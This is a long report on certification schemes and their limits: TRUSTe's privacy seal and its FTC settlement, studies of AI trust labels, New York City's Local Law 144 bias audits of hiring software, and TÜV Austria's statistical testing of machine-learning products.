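- FunWebProducts gave away smileys and screensavers that came with a browser toolbar, and advertised the toolbar through other companies' spyware.
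- Maxmoolah offered "free" gifts. A test address given to the site received 485 emails a week.

According to Edelman, TRUSTe replied that Direct Revenue and Maxmoolah no longer held certificates, that it had listed FunWebProducts by mistake, and that a further programme of tests would check Webhancer's practices. It also attributed his conclusions to peculiarities of SiteAdvisor's ratings. Edelman answered that Maxmoolah had been certified for at least 13 months and Direct Revenue for at least eight, and that their practices had been bad all along. Webhancer was still displaying the seal, so visitors would assume that TRUSTe had already done the tests it was now promising.

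The listing error is the most interesting part of the reply because it could affect the numbers. Edelman found six near-identical sites from the same owner on TRUSTe's list, and some of the mistaken entries had been there for 17 months or longer. The result depends on 50 untrustworthy members, about 27 more than TRUSTe would have had at the rate for uncertified sites. If all seven of these sites were among the 50 and none was really a member, the rate would fall to 43 in 917, or 4.7%, which is still nearly double the rate for uncertified sites. The mistaken entries are also a separate problem, because they show that TRUSTe didn't keep an accurate list of the sites it had certified.

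### Why would a bad site buy a seal?

Economists call this pattern *adverse selection*. The term comes from markets like insurance, where one side knows something about itself that the other can't see. Annuities, for example, pay an income for life. Healthy people buy a disproportionate share of them because they expect to collect for longer, which costs the insurer more.

A dishonest site can gain more from a seal than an honest one. Suppose a seal costs $8,000 a year and persuades 5,000 extra visitors to register. An honest shop that earns $1 from each registration would lose $3,000. A site that earns $3 from each, because it sells the email addresses to spammers, would gain $7,000, so the fee would deter only the honest shop.

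A strict certifier would stop this by turning the spammer away. Edelman's data cover only which sites held a seal, so they can't separate the effect of who applied from the effect of whom TRUSTe accepted. But TRUSTe earned a fee only for each site it approved, so it had little financial incentive to reject any. An experiment in India that changed who paid pollution auditors suggests that such incentives matter in practice.

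It is harder to explain why people kept trusting the seal. If visitors had learned that it was worthless, they would have ignored it, sites would have stopped paying for it, and TRUSTe would have closed. Edelman offers two explanations. Some visitors may learn slowly and judge the seal by the sites that carried it years earlier, so later members benefit from the reputation of the first ones. Others may never learn that the seal is worthless, and if there are enough of them, their trust alone can make it worth the fee to sites.

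Sites could measure whether the seal increased registrations by showing it to only some visitors. TRUSTe advertised one member's report that it had, and hundreds of sites renewed every year. Visitors had no comparable way to measure whether the seal protected them. Someone who gets spam after filling out 20 registration forms may not know which site is responsible.

If the slow-learning explanation is right, the quality of members should fall over time. Edelman took old member lists from the Internet Archive and looked up each site's current SiteAdvisor rating.

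| Date | TRUSTe members | Untrustworthy |
|---|---|---|
| January 1998 | 28 | 0% |
| January 1999 | 319 | 2.2% |
| January 2000 | 1,467 | 1.8% |
| January 2002 | 1,532 | 2.6% |
| April 2005 | 1,269 | 3.1% |
| January 2006 | 1,554 | 3.4% |

(The last figure is lower than 5.4% presumably because this table includes members that were missing from the internet provider's list of popular sites.)

The trend fits the explanation, although the evidence is weaker than it looks. A random sample of 28 ordinary sites would have had about an even chance of containing no bad ones. The method also assumes that a site was bad in 1999 if and only if it was bad in 2006. If fraudulent sites from the early years disappeared before SiteAdvisor could test them, the early figures would be too low. Small sample size is less of a problem for the rise from 1.8% in 2000 to 3.4% in 2006, because both lists have about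 1,500 members.

BBBOnLine was slow to evaluate sites for its stricter privacy seal, and a backlog of applicants built up. After issuing only 631 certificates, it closed the programme to new applicants, apparently because so few sites had joined. It kept its reliability seal, which had some 50,000 members. BBBOnLine scrutinised these members less, and they were somewhat less trustworthy than those with the privacy seal. The more careful certifier therefore left the market for privacy seals to the less careful one, roughly as one would expect when sites choose the certifier and visitors can't tell the seals apart.

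BBBOnLine disclaimed liability for its listings, and TRUSTe's terms prohibited users from relying on its certifications, even though its seal was meant to make people rely on the sites that displayed it. Edelman suggests making certifiers liable when they are negligent, or requiring them to publish complaints about their members. Liability would at least give certifiers a reason to avoid bad approvals.

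### A thousand missed reviews

In November 2014 the FTC, which had endorsed private seals 15 years earlier, accused TRUSTe of deceiving consumers. TRUSTe said on its website that it recertified every member every year. According to the complaint, it had failed to do so more than 1,000 times between 2006 and January 2013.

The complaint also concerned members' privacy policies that still described TRUSTe as a non-profit after it became a for-profit company in 2008. TRUSTe had originally supplied that wording. This could easily have affected how much people trusted the seal, since a non-profit has a less obvious reason to approve a bad site for the fee.

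TRUSTe settled without admitting wrongdoing, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Regulators say Web privacy firm Truste deceived consumers*. It paid $200,000, less than $200 for each missed review. The FTC's final order, from March 2015, prohibits the company from misrepresenting how or when it certifies. The order also requires TRUSTe to provide more detailed reports and keep ten years of records on its certification of children's websites. The FTC had itself approved that certification programme in 2001, as the legal news site JD Supra noted.

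TRUSTe said the problem was limited. By its account, it had missed less than 10% of the reviews due in the period, all for clients with multi-year contracts, and had since fixed the process. Privacy Laws & Business' *TRUSTe settles charges with US FTC* (2014) quotes chief executive Chris Babel's explanation that over 90% of those clients had two-year contracts, so "the vast majority were reviewed every other year".

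That is somewhat reassuring, but the 10% figure understates the problem because its denominator includes clients on one-year contracts, who were not affected. The share of missed reviews must have been higher among clients with longer contracts. Babel also concedes the main point, that a visitor in those years could have seen a seal based on a review nearly two years old, even though TRUSTe promised yearly reviews.

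The FTC's case was about how TRUSTe described its own work. The agency did not allege that the members whose reviews TRUSTe skipped had behaved badly. An investigator can check a certifier's description of its work against its records, but website visitors had no access to TRUSTe's records, and the missed reviews continued for more than six years.

### TRUSTe's seal for responsible AI

TRUSTe's successor, TrustArc, still issues the TRUSTe seal and now offers it for AI. TrustArc says its *Responsible AI Certification* lets customers show that their "AI data governance is accountable, fair in practice, and transparently used". The criteria have seven headings, including "valid and reliable", "safe" and "fair (with risk of harmful bias managed)". They draw on the EU AI Act, NIST's risk framework, an ISO/IEC standard for managing AI, and principles from the OECD, a group of mostly wealthy countries.

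A TrustArc employee first guides the customer through an assessment. The customer then gets a report on where it falls short, advice on how to fix this, and templates for the necessary documents. If the customer passes, it receives the seal and a letter of attestation. TrustArc reviews the customer once a year and offers a service for resolving privacy disputes.

This is more than the old privacy seal required, at least on paper. But TrustArc describes an assessment of an organisation's governance and documents, and mentions no test of a model. "Valid and reliable" and "fair in practice" are claims about how a system behaves, so a buyer should ask what evidence TrustArc requires for them.

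TrustArc also advises the applicants it then judges. A company that follows the advice could become more trustworthy before it gets the seal, but advising also gives TrustArc a reason to approve a customer that has bought the advice and filled in the templates. TrustArc advertises more than 10,000 certifications across its programmes, but not the number of applicants it has turned away, which would be more useful to a buyer.

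Poor AI certificates may also be harder to expose than poor website seals. SiteAdvisor could count emails and scan for spyware on half a million sites. *Understanding How Information Asymmetries About AI System Capabilities Affect Market Outcomes* (2026) points out that users of AI systems often can't verify quality either before or after use. To repeat Edelman's study on certified hiring programs, an outsider would need access to the programs and a record of which applicants should have been hired.

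### Do labels change what people think?

This matters only if people pay attention to labels. In *Certification Labels for Trustworthy AI*, Scharowski, Benk and colleagues (2023) asked members of the public in Switzerland about an existing label, the Digital Trust Label of the Swiss Digital Initiative, a non-profit foundation.

The label is for digital services in general, with or without AI, and its procedure is stricter than TRUSTe's was. Outside auditors check a service against 35 criteria, and a separate committee reviews their report. The applicant must fix any failures before receiving the label, which lasts three years and involves two audits in that time. Twelve of the criteria concern security, eight data protection, nine reliability and six "fair user interaction", such as equal treatment of users. Reliability here includes keeping the service running, which is different from giving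 correct answers.

The researchers first interviewed 12 people for 60 to 90 minutes each. Most liked the idea of a label and thought it would increase their trust, especially in how their data was used. They wanted the auditors to have no financial ties to the companies. Several noticed that the label left out accuracy, and some worried that a label without it could lead to "blind trust". One participant wanted to know whether an AI had been right 99% of the time or only 80%.

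The interviews also tested whether the definitions of the four headings matched what the 12 interviewees expected. The definition of security matched for 11 of them, data protection for nine, reliability for eight, and fair user interaction for only two. People who see the word "fair" on a label are therefore likely to assume the product has a quality that the auditors never checked.

In the second part, 302 people chose one high-stakes use of AI (medical diagnosis, hiring or loan approval) and one low-stakes use (music recommendations, route planning or price comparison). They rated from 0 to 100 how much they would trust each AI and how willing they would be to use it. The researchers then introduced the label and its criteria, and asked them to give both ratings again, assuming the AI had the label.

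| | Without the label | With the label | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust, high stakes | 49.4 | 58.5 | +9.1 |
| Willingness to use, high stakes | 52.9 | 61.3 | +8.4 |
| Trust, low stakes | 66.7 | 73.3 | +6.6 |
| Willingness to use, low stakes | 71.5 | 76.2 | +4.6 |

The increases are statistically significant and small to medium in size. People still trusted a labelled AI in a high-stakes use less than an unlabelled AI that picked music or planned a route. Although 81% would rather use an AI with the label than one without it, only 55% agreed that the label addressed their concerns.

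The design probably exaggerates the effect. The same people gave both ratings within a 15-minute survey, with an explanation of the label in between, so they could guess what the researchers were looking for. No comparison group rated the scenarios twice without hearing about a label. Outside a survey, hardly anyone has the criteria explained to them before seeing the logo. The AI systems were also only descriptions, so the study can't show whether the extra trust would have been deserved.

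Other studies disagree about whether labels raise trust. *In seal we trust?* (Wischnewski, Krämer and colleagues, 2024), a preregistered experiment, found that seals generally made no difference to trust in AI systems, except among people who trusted the institution that issued the seal. Participants most wanted seals that verified the AI system itself, but understood these seals least. *Beyond Black Boxes*, a 2026 paper, found that labels increased trust and people's intention to use an AI system, and also lowered trust in systems without a label. Trusting unlabelled systems less is reasonable if the label is informative, but a label that works like TRUSTe's old seal pushes people towards the worse systems.

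*Formal verification for robo-advisors* (2025), a study of automated investment advice, reviews some of the earlier conflicting results and describes one attempt to reconcile them. On this account, labels increase trust in a system only when its trustworthiness is below a certain threshold. If that is right, developers of mediocre systems have the most to gain from a label, which is the condition under which adverse selection causes harm.

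People seem to distinguish between a certificate and a company's praise for itself. In *How to Certify AI*, Kahdan, Stead and Salge (2024) found that self-certification had a negligible effect on how trustworthy an AI seemed. For high-risk uses, people put more trust in certification of the application itself than of the development process or the company's management system. This preference is sound, but it helps people only if the label makes clear which of these the certifier examined.

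### When a certified system makes mistakes

Most of these studies measure trust in a system that people have only read about. Magdalena Wischnewski and three co-authors had people use one in an online experiment, which they presented at a 2026 conference on human-computer interaction. *Certified But Imperfect*, a summary of their paper by the AI consultancy OwnYourAI, gives the main results. The 644 participants used an AI system to identify bacterial infestations. The systems differed in reliability, and only some had a certificate. The researchers measured trust and vigilance, meaning how closely people intended to watch the system, before and after use.

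Before people used the systems, the certificate had a modest effect. Average trust was 3.53 for certified systems and 3.19 for uncertified ones, while average vigilance was 3.67 and 3.87 respectively. After use, how well the system had performed was the strongest predictor of trust and vigilance, and the certificate no longer had a direct effect on either.

Certification did affect trust indirectly. Participants who had expected more of a certified system were more disappointed when it performed badly, and this disappointment reduced their trust. Certifying an unreliable product may therefore hurt its developer if customers can see the product's mistakes.

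Among people using an unreliable system, those who saw a certificate were also better at following its advice when the advice was correct. OwnYourAI presents this as more appropriate reliance, but appropriate reliance also requires rejecting wrong advice. People who simply became readier to follow the system would take more of its advice, whether correct or wrong. Deciding whether the certificate helped them requires knowing how often they followed each kind of advice and roughly how much harm a wrong identification does.

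Participants in the experiment could learn from using the system, but many people who rely on AI can't. A doctor may eventually find out that a diagnostic program missed a tumour, but an employer never finds out how the applicants its hiring program rejected would have done in the job. People who initially trust a system like the hiring program because it has a certificate may never see evidence that could correct their confidence.

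## New York City's bias audits of hiring software

An employer can count how many of its rejected applicants were women or how many were Black, and since July 2023 New York City has required employers to publish a calculation of this kind for some hiring software. Under the New York City Council's *Local Law 144 of 2021, Automated Employment Decision Tools*, an employer may use such software only if an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. Wright, Muenster and colleagues call it the world's first law to require published bias audits of commercial algorithms in *Null Compliance* (2024). The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) wrote the detailed rules and enforces them.

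The criterion, a set of ratios that the auditor calculates, is much narrower than the EU AI Act's "appropriate" accuracy.

### Which tools and which auditors?

The law covers software that uses machine learning or similar techniques to score, rank or classify people who have applied for a job or are up for promotion. DCWP's rules narrow this to cases where the employer relies on the software's output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule conclusions reached in other ways.

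Coverage therefore depends on the employer as well as the software. For example, the law applies if an employer gives a program's score a weight of 40%, and an interview and a work sample 30% each. If another employer gives the same program's score and the interview 35% each, the law doesn't apply, because the score no longer outweighs every other criterion. According to the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), a set of answers to common questions, software that searches a bank of CVs for people to invite is also exempt, because those people haven't applied yet.

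To count as independent, an auditor must have had no part in developing, distributing or using the tool. During the audit, it also cannot work for the employer or the vendor, or have a significant financial interest in either. The vendor may still choose the auditor and arrange the audit. This standard is close to the ISO/IEC definition of independence but much weaker than the stricter one, which rules out any contract between the auditor and the party it audits. The auditor does not need to be accredited, and DCWP keeps no list of approved auditors.

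*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out that the rules also let the auditor decide how to get access to the algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. The required calculations need only a spreadsheet of applicants and outcomes, so an auditor can complete them without seeing the software.

The employer must then publish a summary on its website with the date of the audit, the source of the data, the number of applicants in each group, and each group's selection rate and impact ratio. The employer must also tell applicants who live in the city about the software at least ten business days before using it, though a general notice on its website is enough. Applicants may ask for a different selection process, but the employer doesn't have to provide one.

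The penalty is up to $500 for a first violation and between $500 and $1,500 for each later one, and each day of use counts as a separate violation. Wright and colleagues put the theoretical maximum at $547,500 a year. The law's duties fall on employers, although most lease the software from vendors that know far more about it.

### What the impact ratio measures

A group's selection rate is the share of its applicants whom the software moves forward. The impact ratio compares that rate with the highest rate of any group:

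impact ratio = selection rate of the group / selection rate of the most selected group

If the software selects 40 of 100 applicants in one group and 28 of 100 in another, the selection rates are 0.40 and 0.28, and the second group's impact ratio is 0.28 / 0.40 = 0.70. The auditor calculates impact ratios separately for sex, for race and ethnicity, and for combinations such as Asian women.

Under the *four-fifths rule*, a guideline in US employment practice, a ratio below 0.8 suggests that a selection method may be discriminating and deserves a closer look. In the example, the software would have had to select 32 people from the second group to reach a ratio of 0.8. Wright and colleagues stress that this is a rule of thumb, and that a ratio above or below 0.8 doesn't establish whether an employer has discriminated.

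Local Law 144 doesn't adopt the guideline or set any other pass mark. An employer whose software has a ratio of 0.70, or even 0.30, can publish the figure and keep using the software without breaking this law. Other laws against discrimination still apply, but DCWP leaves employers to work out what those require. A completed audit therefore shows that someone calculated the ratios, not that the software is fair.

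Even a high ratio is limited evidence of fairness. A program that chose applicants by lottery would score close to 1.00 in any large sample but would be useless for finding good staff. The ratio can also be high despite a large difference in rejection rates when most people pass. If the software moves forward 95 of 100 applicants in one group and 80 of 100 in another, the ratio is 0.84, yet it rejects people in the second group four times as often. No measure would remove every such problem, because reasonable definitions of fairness can conflict, as they did for the loan model.

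The audits don't cover age or disability. The first US government settlement over a hiring algorithm, in 2023, involved a program that automatically screened out older applicants. That program could have had excellent ratios in an audit under Local Law 144.

For software that gives scores, the auditor must at least find the median score of all applicants and compare the share of each group that scored above it. Suppose 200 people apply, 100 from each of two groups, and 50 from each group score above the median. The ratio of those shares is 1.00. But suppose the employer interviews only the top 20, of whom 16 come from the first group and four from the second. The ratio of the groups' interview rates is 0.25, and the rules do not require the auditor to calculate it.

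### How the same software can get different ratios

Galdon Clavell and González Sendino built a tool for these audits, which their company sells. In *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems* (2025), they list the reliability of the data and the inclusion of demographic groups among the problems they met.

Small groups make the impact ratio unstable. DCWP's rules include a hypothetical audit of a "culture fit" score with 168 applicants. Three of the four Native Hawaiian or Pacific Islander men score above the median, compared with two of the four women from the same group. The men's impact ratio is 1.00 and the women's is 0.67, a difference that comes from one person.

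Chance can produce gaps between larger groups too. If the software in the first example treated both groups alike, a gap at least as wide as 40 to 28 would still occur about 7% of the time. With 1,000 applicants in each group and the same selection rates, chance would very rarely produce a gap that wide. The published ratio is 0.70 in both cases, and DCWP hasn't set a standard for statistical significance.

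To limit this problem, the rules let an auditor leave out the ratio for any group that makes up less than 2% of the data. A percentage cutoff is poorly suited to this because a ratio's precision depends largely on how many people are in the group. Four people out of 168 are 2.4% of the data, so the auditor has to include their ratio, but an auditor with data on a million applicants could leave out a group of 19,000, which is large enough for a precise figure.

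The exception can also remove the result that most needs attention. In another of DCWP's imaginary audits, with 2,571 applicants, the only combined group with a ratio below 0.8 is Native American women, at 0.789. The software selected seven of the 17. The auditor could omit that ratio, although the summary would still have to give the group's size and selection rate, so a reader could calculate it. In the real audits that Wright and colleagues collected, 20% of the ratios were missing for this reason, mostly those of indigenous groups.

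Many applicants don't state their race or sex. The auditor reports the number of these applicants but leaves them out of the calculation, and DCWP forbids guessing their group, whether from a name or with software. Suppose 50 more people had applied in the first example without stating their group, and the software had selected 25 of them. The published ratio would still be 0.70, but the second group's true ratio would be 0.88 if all 50 belonged to that group and 0.65 if they all belonged to the first.

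An employer may also rely on an audit that pools data from several employers using the same software, if that employer has contributed its own data or has never used the software. The table shows how pooling could affect the employer in the first example.

| | First group selected | Second group selected | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| This employer | 40 of 100 | 28 of 100 | 0.70 |
| Other employers | 360 of 900 | 360 of 900 | 1.00 |
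| Pooled audit | 400 of 1,000 | 388 of 1,000 | 0.97 |

The employer can publish the pooled ratio of 0.97, although the ratio among its own applicants is 0.70. Pooling can also make unbiased software look biased. If one employer selects 60% of applicants from each group and most of its applicants are from the first group, while another selects 20% from each group and most of its applicants are from the second, the pooled ratio will be low even though neither employer's software favours either group. The employers don't have to be hiring for the same type of job.

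Pooling employers' data is useful because a small employer may have too few applicants for a meaningful calculation, and an employer new to the software has no data of its own. But the pooled result describes the software's average customer, while an applicant wants to know about the employer they are applying to.

### Eighteen audits among 391 employers

In October and November 2023, a few months after enforcement began, Wright and colleagues had 155 Cornell University students look for audits and notices as a job seeker would. The students searched the websites of 391 employers, spending up to 30 minutes on each. After checking what the students found and writing to the employers, the researchers counted 18 audit reports and 13 notices. Only 11 employers had published both. Of the 267 employers that were advertising jobs in New York City at the time, 14 had posted an audit.

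The researchers say that nobody can calculate a compliance rate from this 5% figure, because an outsider can't tell why an employer has no audit on its website. The employer may not use such software. It may use it but have decided that the law doesn't apply, not have heard of the law, or still be looking for an auditor. It may have had an audit and not published it. It may send its notice by email, which the students would have missed because they didn't submit applications, or it may have put the documents somewhere hard to find. Some of these would be breaches and others not, an ambiguity that Wright and colleagues call "null compliance".

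Of the 26 employers that replied, 23 said the law did not apply to them. One said it used such software elsewhere but had stopped using it for jobs in New York. Another had published an audit with a disclaimer that, in its opinion, the law didn't cover its tool.

The sample came mostly from employers that hire Cornell graduates, so warehouses and restaurants may behave differently. The search was also early, so some employers may have posted audits since.

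The posted audits were nearly all favourable, with nine of 386 impact ratios below 0.8. Auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many tools on the market, perhaps most, fall short of the four-fifths guideline, though the software used in New York may be more even-handed. Several auditors had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to post it. One employer had taken down a report with two ratios below 0.8 before the students began. It may have stopped using the software, but it didn't answer the researchers' questions.

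Withholding a bad result may even be cheaper than publishing it. A published ratio of 0.70 is evidence that a rejected applicant can use in court, and a discrimination case can cost far more than the city's penalties. In April 2025 President Trump told federal agencies to give low priority to cases based on unequal outcomes alone, but applicants can still sue. Employers with poor results therefore have a reason not to publish them, so the published ratios can't show how fair hiring software is in general.

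### One problem or seventeen?

The New York State Comptroller audited enforcement by the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP), covering July 2023 to June 2025, and published the results in December 2025. DCWP had reviewed 32 companies with published bias audits and found one case of non-compliance. State auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026).

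*NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, by Timko and Schmidt, reports that the potential violations concerned the quality of the audits, the independence of the auditors, the data and methods, and the way companies posted the results. Nobody has fully investigated these potential violations, and one company may account for several. Even so, differences of opinion can't easily explain the gap between one and 17. DCWP had a workbook for such reviews and an arrangement to consult the city's technology office, but had used neither. The 32 companies had all published something, so the review couldn't reveal much about employers that use such software and post nothing.

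The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) relied mainly on complaints to enforce the law and received very few. State auditors found one likely reason when they called the city's 311 hotline posing as complainants. Three-quarters of their calls about hiring software never reached DCWP, and one caller was told to take the complaint to the employer. A more basic reason is that applicants who get no notice usually don't know that software was involved.

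In June 2025, before the audit came out, DCWP's then commissioner told the City Council that the agency was not an expert in AI or discrimination and had received no new resources for the law (Mayuga (2025), in *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga*). In its reply to the Comptroller, DCWP said it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance. That is true, but the agency waits for complaints and misses most of them, so it wouldn't see such evidence.

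### What the city has changed

DCWP accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part, according to Timko and Schmidt, whose firm sells AI audits. The agency promised to give clearer instructions for complaints, improve tracking, strengthen its reviews of published audits with help from the technology office, and use interviews and demonstrations of the software. But it declined to study why complaints were so rare, set up a process for finding breaches that nobody had complained about, or fully investigate the potential violations the state auditors had found.

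There is less evidence that the promises have been kept than that they were made. In August 2026, *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (Cunningham and Witt, 2026) still discussed what would follow "if" DCWP carried out the recommendations. The department's web page takes online complaints about missing audits, summaries and notices but doesn't mention any change to the 2023 rules.

The agency itself has changed more. Its new commissioner, Sam Levine, ran consumer protection at the FTC, and Mayor Zohran Mamdani has given the agency more money and staff. It also has a new research and analytics division, according to *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026), a warning to clients from the law firm WilmerHale. The warning advises companies to list their automated hiring tools. Levine's strategy for AI stresses enforcing existing laws (The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards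 regulation and protections* (2026)). The New York City Council's *Local Law 25 of 2026* (2026) requires a study of how such tools affect employees.

All this makes stricter enforcement more likely, and the new division could address the lack of expertise that the former commissioner described. But as of early December 2026, the city doesn't seem to have announced any penalties under Local Law 144.

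Illinois and Connecticut have taken different approaches. Since January 2026, Illinois has prohibited employers from using AI that has a discriminatory effect, whether or not anyone has audited it. Connecticut's law, which applies from October 2027, borrows from New York City's but requires notices and no audit. It lets courts consider an employer's own bias testing when someone sues, which gives employers a reason to test without requiring them to publish the results.

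### What did the HireVue audit show?

Some vendors commissioned audits before any law required them. HireVue, which sells software that scores recorded job interviews, hired ORCAA, the auditing firm of the mathematician Cathy O'Neil. In January 2021 HireVue announced that the audit had found its assessments worked as advertised with regard to fairness and bias. It also announced that it had stopped analysing applicants' faces.

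Alex Engler, then a researcher at the Brookings Institution, objected in *Fast Company* that the audit didn't support such a broad conclusion. ORCAA had looked at only one use of the software, a set of ready-made tests for people at the start of their careers. It hadn't examined HireVue's facial analysis, which critics had attacked.

HireVue could answer that its announcement had said the audit covered the early-career tests, and that it had invited the auditor voluntarily. The company said it ended facial analysis because software had become so much better at analysing language that the video images added little. On this account, it had no reason to audit a feature it was abandoning.

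Both sides may have their facts right. The audit's conclusion could be true of the tests ORCAA examined, and a busy personnel manager could still conclude that an auditor had cleared all of HireVue's products. This is the "abstraction error" that Brundage and colleagues warn about, and HireVue had a commercial reason not to discourage it.

Another vendor, pymetrics, gave its auditors much more access. The company scored applicants on how they played computer games, and it let researchers from Northeastern University inspect its source code. In 2021 Christo Wilson and his co-authors, four of whom worked for pymetrics, reported that the software tested its models against the four-fifths guideline, as the company claimed. The researchers did not set out to test whether people who did well at the games would do well at a job. An employer would need to know that before buying the software, but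 more access would not have answered the question, because the audit only examined the company's claim about the guideline.

Readers can check New York's reports more easily than either of these audits, because employers have to publish the number of applicants and the selection rate for each group. A reader can recalculate the ratios, work out a missing one, or notice that a group has only four people. State auditors could challenge DCWP's reviews partly because the claims were specific enough to test. But an applicant who finds a ratio of 0.97 on an employer's website still has to look at where the data came from. If they came from a vendor's pool, the figure may describe other employers' applicants for other kinds of job, and only the employer and its auditor can say what the ratio would be for the employer's own applicants.

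## TÜV Austria's statistical certificate for machine-learning products

The ratios that New York City requires for hiring software measure how often it selects people from different groups, not how often it makes mistakes. TÜV Austria, a testing and inspection company, offers a certificate for machine-learning products that is meant to cover mistakes too. It relies on ordinary statistics, which can estimate how often a large neural network is wrong from a proper random sample, even though nobody can prove that the network will always be right.

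TÜV Austria began work on the certificate, called "Trusted AI", in 2019 with the Institute for Machine Learning at Johannes Kepler University Linz. The Software Competence Center Hagenberg, a research company, joined them in 2022. In 2023 the partners founded a joint venture, TRUSTIFAI, to bring the service to more customers.

### What the scheme covers

*Trusted Artificial Intelligence* (Winter, Eder and colleagues, 2021) presented the first version of the scheme, a catalogue of about 200 requirements covering secure software development, the machine-learning model, and ethics and data protection. The developer first looks for gaps in its own preparations. Auditors then read the documentation, interview the people responsible and inspect the technical records. The certificate lasts three years, with a further audit every year or after a major change. TÜV Austria says the whole process takes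 three to four months.

The catalogue applies only to supervised learning, in which developers train a model on examples labelled with the right answer, such as photographs of metal parts marked "scratched" or "intact". An auditor can check the finished model against examples labelled in the same way. Winter and colleagues contrast this with AlphaGo, a program that learned the board game Go by trying to win. Nobody can certify that each of its moves is correct, because a move that looks silly may win the game.

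The catalogue also sorts products into four levels of criticality and covers only the lower two. At level 1 a failure harms nobody, and at level 2 it could cause limited, temporary injury. At levels 3 and 4 a failure could kill people, so a tumour detector would have been out of scope.

Because of this restriction, an auditor could rely on the developer's own test records for the products that the 2021 scheme covered. At level 2, the developer must try the model on entirely new data under safe and realistic conditions, but the catalogue requires an independent party to supervise that trial only from level 3 upwards. A buyer should ask who drew the test cases and who ran the test.

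In *Safe and Certifiable AI Systems*, Schweighofer, Brune and colleagues (2025) describe a second edition of the catalogue, which they have tried to align with the EU AI Act. TÜV Austria's product page still limits certification to supervised learning. In September 2026, a company press release, *Vertrauenswürdige KI* (APA-OTS, 2026), advertised a complete service, from an initial review and gap analysis through technical inspection to a TÜV Austria certificate.

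The people who have described the scheme in most detail work for the organisations that sell it. TÜV Austria decides whether customers pass and part-owns the company that helps them prepare, so it has much the same reason for leniency as TrustArc. TRUSTIFAI's managing director says in the press release that trust comes from verifiable evidence, not self-assessment. The release refers to "numerous" projects but doesn't give the number of certificates issued or refused. Schweighofer and colleagues state that the scheme isn't accredited.

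Outsiders can't easily check the criteria either. Applicants receive a list of requirements, but the auditor keeps the full catalogue, with notes on what counts as proof, private. When Autischer and colleagues reviewed certification catalogues for their 2025 trial, they could use TÜV Austria's only as a reference point because it wasn't public. This is not unusual. *Estimating the Brittleness of AI* (2020) notes that most standards for critical industries, apart from military ones, are behind paywalls.

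The statistical method, at least, is public.

### Three steps to "functional trustworthiness"

Nessler, Hochreiter and Doms (2023), in *Functional trustworthiness of AI systems by statistically valid testing*, use "functional trustworthiness" for the part of trustworthiness that depends on what the trained model does. They compare an AI system to a knife that its maker has tested on apples, broccoli and ripe watermelons. The knife then squashes bent cucumbers and fails on one variety of apple, which the earlier tests gave no reason to expect. A buyer would want to know how likely the knife is to fail in an ordinary household kitchen. To find out, someone must define an ordinary kitchen, decide how much failure is tolerable, and test the knife on randomly chosen fruit and vegetables.

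The developer first defines the application domain in a way that lets a tester draw samples from it. The definition covers the intended use, the technical conditions (such as the resolution of a camera), and the procedure for picking cases. Schweighofer and colleagues illustrate why the procedure matters using the example of software that looks for scratches on metal parts, 80% of them blue and 20% red. If the tester picks parts at random from production, software that is right about every blue part and wrong about every red one scores 80%. If the tester picks equal numbers of each colour, a score of 80% means the software is right about at least 60% of the red parts. A reader who sees only "80% accurate" can't tell which procedure the tester used.

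The developer then sets minimum performance requirements, which should follow from an analysis of the consequences of each kind of mistake. For the scratch detector, a missed scratch might lead to a complaint and a false alarm to a wasted part, so the two could have different limits. The developer sets these limits before the test so that it can't adjust them to fit the result. Schweighofer and colleagues let the acceptable error probability depend on the risk that the developers "are willing to bear". Statistical testing can therefore show that a product meets its limits, but not that they are strict enough for the people affected by its mistakes.

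Finally, someone tests the finished model on independent random samples from the domain. Neither the model nor its developers may have seen these cases before, which is harder to ensure than it sounds. Schweighofer and colleagues cite a well-known program for detecting pneumonia. Its developers randomly split 112,120 chest X-rays from 30,805 patients, using 80% for training and 20% for checking. Many patients therefore had X-rays in both groups, and the program could score well by memorising features of individual patients. When the developers later kept each patient's images together, performance fell.

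Nessler and colleagues oppose fixed test sets for certification on similar grounds, because information about the test would eventually leak into training.

This kind of test would reveal the flaw in the cancer program from Simion and Kelp's example, because a random sample of real patients would include many of the common tumours the program can't recognise.

### The complaint about EU law

Nessler and colleagues, writing while the AI Act was still a draft, complained that it required a huge volume of documents but no testable level of quality. The draft required "sufficiently representative" test data, a phrase they call meaningless unless the data is a random sample from a well-defined domain, drawn after the model has been trained. They also thought the rules about unbiased training data were misdirected. A balanced training set can still produce a biased model, so the model itself should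 be tested for bias.

They have a commercial interest in this argument, since a law that required such tests would create customers for TÜV Austria. Their criticism of Article 15, which requires only "appropriate" accuracy, is still fair. It goes too far in one respect, because Article 9 of the final Act does require providers to test against metrics and probabilistic thresholds that they themselves have defined in advance. A law that covers both exam grading and border control could hardly set a single error rate for every use, but it could have required random sampling.

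### How many tests are enough?

Suppose a company wants to show that its scratch detector fails on fewer than 1% of parts. It tests n parts, drawn independently and at random, and the detector gets all of them right. If the true failure rate were q, the probability of getting one part right would be 1 − q, and the probability of getting all n right would be

(1 − q)ⁿ

The company wants this probability to be no more than 5%, so that a detector with a failure rate of q or worse would rarely pass. Taking logarithms of (1 − q)ⁿ ≤ 0.05 and dividing by ln(1 − q), which is negative and so reverses the inequality, gives

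n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − q)

For q = 1% the right-hand side is 298.07, so the company needs 299 trials without a failure.

| Failure rate to rule out | Trials needed, all without failure |
|---|---|
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 |
| One in a million | About 3 million |

For small q, the number of trials needed is roughly 3/q, so a tenfold stricter limit takes ten times as many trials. Each trial also needs a correct label. If an expert took one minute to label each case, three million cases would take about 25 years of full-time work. Nessler and colleagues accept that this effort is often unavoidable. Testers can sometimes reduce it by sampling dangerous situations more often and correcting for this afterwards, or by using some artificial cases, but each method needs its own mathematical justification.

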